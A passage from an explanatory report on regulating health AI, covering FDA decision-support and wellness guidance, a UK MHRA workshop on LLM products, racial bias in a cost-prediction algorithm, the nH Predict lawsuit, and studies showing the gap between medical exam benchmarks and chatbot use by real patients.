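| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements |

Most of these changes either make the decision more urgent or give the software raw data to interpret, and both are reasonable signs of higher risk. But the examples leave a large gap between 24 hours and "future". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA doesn't say how far ahead a prediction must look to escape review. A company could choose a longer period just to avoid review, even if doctors would find a shorter one more useful.

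Many critics of the old rule argued that developers had to invent alternatives even when clinical guidelines supported one best option, according to the law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that some critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the FDA had imposed conditions that the statute didn't contain. The first argument is strong where there is only one good option, since adding worse treatments to a list doesn't help a doctor.

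Under the new policy, the developer is the first to decide whether only one option is appropriate, and does so without submitting anything for review. If the software wrongly narrows the options to one, a busy doctor may not think of the others, whereas a list would at least show the doctor that there is a choice.

Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA rules, agree that the agency has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. But they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, because a risk score or likely diagnosis could endanger patients if nobody has validated it properly. They also note that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size.

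They also point out the legal oddity that the FDA still considers single-output software to fail the third test but has chosen not to act. It can therefore reverse the policy more easily than if it had declared the software exempt. Another law firm, Honigman, describes the changes more calmly in *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, as added flexibility, not a wholesale revision.

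### A wider wellness category

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products for healthy living. A company can make general claims about things like sleep, fitness or stress. It can also mention a chronic disease if doctors widely accept that a healthy lifestyle helps with it.

Whether the policy applies depends heavily on the exact claim. A company may say that its app records sleep and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle. If it says the same app helps treat an anxiety disorder, the policy no longer applies.

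In January the FDA reversed its earlier position and extended the wellness category to some sensors that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose without piercing the skin. Gonzalez and Newberger recount that the FDA had sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a wearable that estimates blood pressure. The agency argued that blood pressure was "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company said about wellness. The new guidance gives a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure as an example of an acceptable wellness product.

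To keep a sensor in the wellness category, a company must not present it as a substitute for an authorised device, claim medical-grade accuracy, or use it to guide treatment. If the sensor's readings look like those used in clinics, the company must have validated them, for example through its own testing or published research. The FDA does not review this validation before sale, and it says that being in the wellness category doesn't show that a product is safe or effective.

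A wearable is allowed to tell its user that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but not to call the reading abnormal or name a disease. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this restriction to confuse people, who will be advised to see a doctor but not told why. Someone with dangerously high blood pressure might ignore such a vague message. Validating the sensor would measure the accuracy of its readings but not this harm, which depends on what people do after reading the message.

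Fairness is another argument for the new policy. Large technology companies have sold watches with heart rate monitors for years without FDA review. Smaller, more cautious companies that asked the agency about similar products often learned that theirs were medical devices. The revised guidance gives both groups the same rule.

### TORTUS and Nu at the UK workshop

British regulators face the same problem with software built on large language models, which generate text in response to almost any input. On 5 February 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) brought together people from industry, medicine, academia and regulation to discuss the problem. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, published in June, records their views and is not the regulator's policy.

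TORTUS, one of the two products they discussed, listens to a consultation, transcribes it and turns it into clinical notes and letters. Its maker already self-declares it as a medical device in Class I, the lowest-risk class. If TORTUS began to help with diagnosis or treatment decisions, it would probably move to a higher class with stricter requirements for evidence.

The line between documentation and decision support is hard to draw exactly. A note-taking product must choose which parts of a conversation are clinically relevant, and a doctor may later base a decision on that selection. Participants pointed out that omitting an allergy is far more serious than many other errors in a summary, so an overall error rate is a poor measure of the danger. They also noted that even a low error rate can affect many patients once a product is widely used, and that there are no established standards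 for benchmarking this kind of software.

The main safeguard is that the doctor checks the note. Workshop participants described a "reliance bias paradox", in which doctors who find the software accurate gradually stop checking. A test of transcription accuracy wouldn't detect this, and software that scores better might make it more likely. The workshop report doesn't say how often doctors stop checking.

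The other product was Nu, an AI health coach from the digital health company Numan. Numan presents Nu as a wellness tool rather than a medical device, and monitors its conversations with a system called Aegis. The company planned to add personalised explanations of blood test results. Participants thought Nu would approach the legal boundary between the two categories if it began to interpret a person's medical data, or was presented as managing, diagnosing or treating a condition.

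Even then, participants could not tell from the current rules whether telling someone that they have low iron is a diagnosis, or whether it becomes one only if the software says they are anaemic. They also felt that advice to walk 10,000 steps a day, which is normally lifestyle advice, could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication.

#### Signal words and disclaimers

Participants identified wording that tends to suggest a medical purpose:

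- verbs such as "alleviate", "analyse", "assess", "diagnose", "estimate", "evaluate", "prescribe", "reduce" and "screen"
- words for a condition, such as "abnormality", "disease", "disorder" and "syndrome"
- outputs about changing a dose or treatment, or about the risk of a particular condition

They accepted that no single word is decisive, and that the intended user and the person making the decision also matter. A product's name can imply a medical purpose too, so they advised against names such as "Clinical Companion" for a non-clinical tool.

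They also regarded "You have this disease" as medical advice, but not "You may have this disease". This is one of their weaker suggestions, because a developer could add "may" to every answer without changing how the software works, and a worried user might react to both sentences the same way.

The participants' reasoning about disclaimers was stronger. A company can state that its chatbot is no substitute for a doctor, but it can't fully control what the chatbot writes. Users may not know which uses the company has tested, so they can't easily tell when the chatbot goes beyond them. Participants therefore wanted a product's legal status to depend on its actual functions and risks. They recommended technical limits, such as restricting answers to predefined uses, blocking diagnoses in non-clinical tools and telling users to seek professional help when they describe something dangerous.

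Workshop participants recognised that limiting which questions a regulated tool answers could backfire. If the tool refuses too many, people may turn to a general chatbot that answers them. The tool's safety record would then look good, because any harm would come from another company's product. Participants recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. This would be hard to enforce, because they had struggled to define the boundary between advice and information. It would also remove useful answers along with dangerous ones. The workshop report has no figures on how many people switch, so the concern is plausible but unproven.

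Participants suggested that companies with products near the boundary publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product isn't a medical device and how they prevent it from acquiring medical functions. The MHRA couldn't enforce these statements, but they would give outsiders a specific claim to check.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA issued its revised guidance. The product is a separate part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and wellness apps, then ask about test results, prepare for appointments or get advice on diet and exercise. In the announcement, OpenAI said it was meant to support medical care, not replace it, and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

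OpenAI said that more than 260 doctors had given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times. It also evaluated the model behind the product with HealthBench, its own benchmark, which scores answers against criteria written by doctors, such as safety, clarity and whether the model tells people to seek care when they should. This is much more testing than a typical wellness claim would require. However, both methods test the model's answers, so they can't show whether people understand those answers or act on them sensibly.

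ChatGPT Health already offers to explain a person's own test results, much like the feature that participants in the UK workshop thought could bring Nu close to being a medical device. This function suggests that ChatGPT Health could be a medical device, which conflicts with OpenAI's stated purpose for it. The American exemption for decision support doesn't resolve the conflict, because it covers only software for professionals.

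In practice, commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview, MedTech Dive reports. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that she considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. The argument against regulating them is that people have long looked up symptoms in books and online, and regulating every general source of health information as a device would be impractical. That argument is weaker for a product that reads someone's medical records and answers questions about them.

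### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency states on its web page that the paper is not draft or final guidance and does not propose any policy. The FDA also left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

The first idea is to judge risk on two scales. One is how independently the software acts, from providing information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause.

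Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

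The FDA would judge how directive the software is by what it tells people. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. The agency would also consider how a whole conversation might develop, because a chat that begins with general information can end with advice to act. It would count sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm too, so a developer couldn't get a good result just by making its software extremely cautious.

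#### Testing competency

The second idea, which the FDA is considering, is to assess software in a similar way to doctors, who show their competence through exams and supervised practice without being tested on every case they might see. Developers can test conventional software on a representative sample of inputs. This may not be feasible for generative AI, because users can ask so many things and get so many different answers, according to a passage quoted by Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

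A developer would first run benchmarks on the finished product as users will receive it, and not only on the language model inside it. This matters because instructions, safety filters and connections to other software can all change how the product behaves. Innolitics lists ten areas that the benchmarks could cover, including whether the software:

- recognises an emergency and responds in time
- stays within its intended scope when users try to push it beyond that
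- admits uncertainty
- calculates doses correctly
- gives consistent answers when someone rephrases a question
- works equally well for different groups of people

The developer would then check how the product performs in realistic clinical conditions. It could run the product on past cases, run it alongside normal care with its answers hidden, or conduct a prospective study with patients. Riskier products would need stronger evidence, and the FDA said some products might not need a prospective study.

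This task definition would be much broader than the one for the first stroke alert, which Viz.ai tested only on stored scans. Testing against it could show that a chatbot starts giving diagnoses after twenty messages, or reassures people who need urgent care. But if the developer tested only on benchmarks and past cases, it would still not measure harms that depend on how people respond to the software.

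The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale if companies monitored their products more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which has a commercial interest because it sells regulatory and engineering services to developers, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a product, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The point about changing products is sound, but monitoring works only if someone can recognise the failure, and patients who use the product before that happens bear the risk.

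#### Criticism and responses

The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA did not explain which generative AI functions are devices. It is therefore unclear which products the framework would cover, and a developer could avoid even a very good competency test by describing its chatbot as a wellness tool. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) adds that the FDA discussed how to test these products without explaining how developers should decide what performance is good enough.

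The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by independence and consequences, but objects to broad claims of "competency". It wants developers to test specific tasks under the conditions of intended use, such as gathering information about a patient, identifying suitable treatments and recognising when someone needs more urgent care. These tasks overlap heavily with the FDA's proposed areas, so the Chamber and the FDA may disagree more about what a good result would prove than about what to test.

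The Chamber also warned that sharp boundaries between risk categories could lead manufacturers to "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". Harrison.ai's petition had made a similar point about how regulation shapes products. The Chamber proposed that requirements rise gradually with risk.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The existing exemption for decision support is instead based on the expectation that a doctor can check the software's reasoning.

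Some companies are avoiding medical device rules for now by concentrating on functions such as administration, which the rules don't cover. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Her account is direct evidence that regulation affects which tasks companies choose. It doesn't show that they are hiding dangerous products, since a company that limits itself to paperwork may also be avoiding riskier uses.

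The number of generative AI devices the FDA has authorised depends on how the term is defined. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not authorised any. But Innolitics cites a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as an example of a language model working under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol, which may explain why the two accounts differ.

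### Similar exemptions outside medicine

The European Union's AI Act also lets some developers decide that strict rules don't apply to them. The Act treats AI in areas such as hiring, education and credit as high-risk, but Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task" such as sorting documents into categories. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the developer has to document its assessment and register the system in a public database. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these high-risk uses from August 2026 until as late as December 2027, and removing the registration duty for exempt systems. Without registration, outsiders would find it much harder to learn which developers had used the exemption.

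Outsiders can conclude little about compliance with New York City's hiring law, because employers decide privately whether it covers their tools. Employers must publish the results of an independent bias audit if they use an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18, or under 5%. This doesn't prove that the other 373 were avoiding the law. Some may not have used such tools, others may have given the scores too little weight for the law to apply, and some audits may have been hard to find. But an employer that wanted to avoid an audit could describe its tool as a minor aid to human judgement, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the description was true. An investigator would need to see which tools each employer used and how much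 its recruiters relied on the scores.

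## Health insurers' algorithms: predicting cost and length of stay

Outsiders can seldom examine the software that organisations use to make decisions about people, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) analyses the inputs, scores and medical records for one such program. American health systems and insurers used it to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Another insurance tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth is being sued over how it used those estimates.

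### Why the developer chose cost

Many American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so the organisers want to give the places to the patients who will benefit most. A patient's benefit is the difference between how they do in the programme and how they would have done without it, so nobody can look it up in a record.

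To get a usable label, developers assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, then used future medical cost as a proxy for need. In *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning through Community Based System Dynamics*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) point out that using this proxy also meant assuming that people with more complex needs will have spent more on care, whatever their background.

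Cost is a practical label because insurance claims record it for every insured patient in the same unit, whereas health has no single precise measure. It is also what the buyer pays. The patients in the 2019 study were in "risk-based" contracts, under which a health system can gain or lose money depending on how much its patients' care costs. Such a buyer can use a list of patients who are likely to be expensive.

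The rest of the industry also chose to predict cost. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. A developer that had switched to predicting illness might have looked worse in that comparison. Obermeyer and colleagues note that non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools, so the buyer's financial interest can't fully explain the choice.

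### Equal costs, unequal health

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict total medical spending in the current year. It did not use race. The health system automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling any of their patients above the 55th.

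Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with similar scores, looking at both what their care cost and how ill they were.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The cost predictions look fair because Black patients cost only 3% to 4% more than white patients with similar scores. A developer who checked only costs, even separately by race, would have found little wrong.

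The difference in health is much larger. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients. This count could understate the gap, because Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits and so may have had more undiagnosed illnesses. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

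The algorithm could predict cost accurately and still misjudge health because the health system spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill. The difference averaged $1,801 per year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Spending on Black patients was lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that poorer patients may struggle to get to appointments because of transport, work or childcare, and that doctors' bias and patients' distrust may also reduce care. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. The cost data can't show how much each cause contributed, but in any case, a more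 accurate prediction of cost would not have removed the bias.

### What happened when the label changed

To estimate how the bias affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

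The 46.5% figure shows how large the disparity was, but it is not a realistic target for a better algorithm. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, and that information isn't available when the prediction is made.

A more realistic estimate comes from three new algorithms that Obermeyer and colleagues trained in the same way on different labels. In the table, "avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and each row describes the patients one algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

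| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. But this group accounted for less of the total spending, so a buyer interested only in finding expensive patients had some reason to keep predicting cost.

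But total cost was a questionable choice even if the goal was to save money. Care management programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on services such as primary care. Avoidable cost is closer to what a programme can reduce, and using it as the label would also have selected more Black patients.

Doctors had the final say on many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. In a simulation that picked patients at random from each band of scores, at the rate doctors had enrolled them, 18.3% were Black, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%. A developer could not have relied on the doctors' review to make up for the wrong label.

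### Developments since 2019

The researchers contacted the algorithm's developer only after finishing their study. The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was an experimental result, and they planned to include improvements in a future version of the product.

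The developer was able to run this test once outsiders suggested it, so it probably could have run it earlier. The study doesn't show that the developer knew about the bias and ignored it. Obermeyer and colleagues treat the case as an example of bias arising inadvertently from a reasonable choice. Convenience and a lack of foresight explain the case better than deliberate avoidance does.

The study did not name the developer, but The Washington Post identified it as Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight of the top American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the results.

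Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under that section on tools that support decisions about patient care. From May 2025 the rule required hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

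Checking whether the 2019 algorithm used race as an input would not have exposed its racial bias. A hospital might still have identified the tool because it used age and sex, but to discover the bias it would have had to compare the health of patients of different races who had the same score. The rule also banned discrimination through these tools, whatever their inputs.

Researchers have since looked for ways to detect a bad label earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method called AEquity on the same three labels. The researchers report that records from only 1,024 patients, half Black and half white, were enough to identify the least biased label. With a sample this small, a hospital could run the check before adopting a tool. However, the method can only compare labels that someone has thought of and recorded.

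*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that adding more data can make a model worse at finding the people who need help if the label is a proxy for need. Suppose that people who live near many specialists spend more on care but are slightly healthier than others. Including their addresses would make the model's cost predictions more accurate but a poorer guide to need.

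Martin and colleagues propose involving affected communities when a team first defines the problem. They think Black patients with experience of the American health system would probably have spotted the flaw in using cost. This is plausible because the flaw concerns access to care rather than a technical detail, but they did not test it.

Much of this research revisits the 2019 example, so it provides little evidence of how common the problem is in current products. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use will produce biased results. One insurer quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* said it used algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", including care management.

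### nH Predict and the end of a nursing stay

After a serious fall or illness, an older patient may leave hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. If the patient has Medicare Advantage, a private insurer provides their Medicare benefits and decides how much of this care to cover. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer generally saves money if a stay is shorter.

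nH Predict compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the person should need, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The tool's developer, naviHealth, became part of Optum in 2020. UnitedHealth therefore owned the developer as well as being one of its customers. The company also served Humana, another large insurer, which faces a similar lawsuit.

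Length of stay is easy to record, and it seems closer to what a nurse or insurer wants to know than cost was to medical need. But it is still a proxy, since some past patients may have gone home because their insurance or money ran out, and others may have stayed longer than they needed to.

#### What the plaintiffs allege

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In the *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023), they allege that the company used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to wrongly deny older patients care they were owed under their plans. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation for one of the two, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

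The plaintiffs also allege that staff had little freedom to depart from the estimates. The news outlet STAT had reported that internal documents set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. The complaint alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who didn't follow the model, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The complaint cites STAT for this, so the lawsuit and the news report are not independent evidence.

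The best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both numbers are right, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving the other 9,980 unreviewed.

People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, so the 90% reversal rate can't be applied to every denial. It also describes the insurer's decisions, which may differ from the model's estimates. Reversals are common across Medicare Advantage. In 2023, insurers denied 3.2 million requests for approval before treatment. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Many wrongful denials therefore probably go unchallenged, but these figures don't measure nH Predict's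 accuracy.

#### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth disputes the central allegation. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* reports that the company has said it uses the tool only as a guide. When the families sued, a spokesperson said the company did not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, but based them on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

If the tool is used only as a guide, a poor estimate might lead to bad planning but would not by itself end anyone's cover. A 1% target would be hard to reconcile with that use, though a target for average stays would leave more room for individual decisions than a limit on each patient's stay.

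### What the courts have decided

As of September 2026, no court had ruled on whether UnitedHealth let the algorithm decide coverage. The rulings up to then determined which claims could continue and what evidence the company had to provide.

On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim allowed two claims to proceed, according to AGG's *UnitedHealthcare must face state law claims in class action suit*: breach of contract and breach of the implied duty to deal fairly under a contract. He dismissed the remaining state law claims, including those for insurance bad faith and unfair practices. UnitedHealth had argued that the federal Medicare Act overrides all the state law claims.

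The two claims survived because they concern how the insurer promised to make decisions. Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the plaintiffs allege plan materials said clinicians would decide what to cover. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the judge separated this question from the denial of benefits. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't confirm them.

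This makes the legal question narrower than the public controversy. The plaintiffs could succeed or fail in showing that UnitedHealth broke its promise, whether or not nH Predict's estimates were good.

Later rulings have given the plaintiffs more access to evidence. A judge refused UnitedHealth's request to narrow discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, at least in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of requests. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) says that the plaintiffs can seek information on how the algorithm works, its development goals and intended benefits, and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement.

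On 1 September 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly prevents courts from awarding damages that would change a price accepted by a regulator (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The plaintiffs had objected that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). Her decision only allows UnitedHealth to make the argument. She also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence. The court had yet to decide whether they could sue on behalf of other members.

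### A wrong label and a disputed use

In the 2019 case, researchers could greatly reduce the bias by changing only the label the algorithm was trained to predict. In the dispute over nH Predict, the plaintiffs object mainly to what the insurer did with the prediction, so a better label would not settle it.

Suppose the model estimates that a patient needs 17 days of care, and the patient needs 20. If staff use the estimate as a guide, they may start planning the patient's return home too early, but a clinician can still extend the stay. If they use it as a limit, the patient loses cover three days too soon. A test on old records would give the model the same accuracy score in both situations.

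Using the estimate as a limit could also make the model look more accurate than it is. Many patients would leave when their cover ended because they couldn't afford to stay, so their stays would match the prediction. A new version trained on those records would then learn from stays that the old version had shortened. It is unknown whether this happened with nH Predict, but strict enforcement of a 1% target would create the conditions for it.

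An insurer could look for harm by checking how often staff depart from the estimate, and how many patients return to hospital or die soon after their cover ends. It would already have much of this data, because it pays for many of the later hospital stays. The documents on nH Predict's goals and intended benefits may show whether UnitedHealth planned to measure any of this.

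## Medical question benchmarks, and what happens when patients use the chatbot

A chatbot can have the medical knowledge to answer a question and still fail to help, because the person asking may leave out an important symptom or not recognise the right answer among several. Developers have mostly tested chatbots on exam questions, which don't measure these failures. In a large randomised study, people who used chatbots named a likely illness less often than people who looked for information in their usual way.

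### Why developers use exam questions

For MedQA, one of the standard tests, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected 12,723 English multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams and practice tests, and set aside 1,273 of them for testing, as described in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would score about 25%.

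One question describes a 27-year-old man with pain when urinating. It gives his temperature, his recent sexual history and the results of several urine tests, then asks for the most likely cause, which is chlamydia. In a clinic, a doctor would have to ask about his sexual history and decide which tests to order.

Exam questions are convenient because they were already free online with their answers, and a program can mark thousands of responses cheaply. Deborah Raji, who studies AI evaluation at the University of California, Berkeley, called exams "the most available medical tests out there" in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* The article also cites a review of studies that evaluated language models in health care, only 5% of which used real patient data. Other exam benchmarks are much larger than MedQA. *Medmarks* (2026) describes MedMCQA,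 which has about 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and practice tests.

Countries use exams to license doctors, which is a better reason than convenience for testing language models with them. But the exams don't have to check whether a medical student can get a clear account of someone's symptoms, because students who pass have also spent years seeing patients under supervision, and a language model may pass without that experience.

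In 2020, the best system Jin and colleagues tested scored 36.7% on MedQA's English questions. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, achieved near-perfect results on tests of medical knowledge, according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. Stronger models have followed, so by late 2026 an exam like MedQA does little to distinguish the leading models.

### The Oxford study

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study of 1,298 people, selected to represent the UK's adult population. They read medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out, and in another, a new mother is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling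 an ambulance.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use anything it liked, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models with no participant involved. The table combines figures from heise, Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* and The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*.

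| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

People who used a chatbot were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, and about as good at choosing what to do. The models on their own were also much worse at choosing what to do than at diagnosing. On average they chose the right action in only 56.3% of cases, so even a perfect conversation would often have led people to the wrong action.

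All three models date from spring 2024, almost two years before *Nature Medicine* published the study in February 2026. According to The Decoder, the researchers did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They also used the models without the background instructions that shape a product like ChatGPT. In UNN's *Oxford study warns of dangers of using AI for medical advice*, Bertalan Mesko suggests that newer health care chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic may do better.

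He may be right, but better diagnosis alone would not be enough, because the old models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. A newer chatbot would have to improve the conversation, for example by asking for missing details and making its main conclusion hard to overlook.

The participants were also acting out a script. Someone who is really ill knows where it hurts but may be too frightened or unwell to describe it clearly, so the study could have made chatbots look either worse or better than they are in ordinary use. How people use them matters because about one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to the researchers cited in Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026).

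### Where the conversations failed

The chat logs show that accuracy fell in two stages. When the models had the full scenario, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so only 65% to 73% of the time. The participants' final answers included a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, at least 30 points lower.

The first drop happened partly because people didn't know which details mattered. In one conversation, Command R+ missed gallstones after the participant left out where the pain was, which a doctor would probably have asked about. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. GPT-4o treated nearly identical symptoms as an emergency in one conversation and a minor headache in another.

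The second drop happened after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions, often mixing good ones with bad, and participants had no reliable way to tell which were which. Participants' final answers listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and only about a third of those were correct.

Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that the high scores the models got "alone" are somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote the queries. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes 95% as the accuracy a patient could expect, and it supports the study's main conclusion, since patients usually lack that expertise.

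Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They compared the models' scores on MedQA questions with the results of people using the same models. The MedQA scores were higher in 26 of 30 comparisons, and in some cases a model scored above 80% on MedQA while people using it scored below 20%.

The researchers also tried simulated patients, using a second language model to play the person asking for help. Simulated patients did better than real people and did not accurately reflect their behaviour. This is probably because a language model given a scenario passes on the relevant details clearly and can recognise which of the suggested conditions fits best. Real participants struggled with both steps, so simulated patients are a poor substitute for them in the parts of the conversation where the chatbots failed.

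### A narrow test and a broad claim

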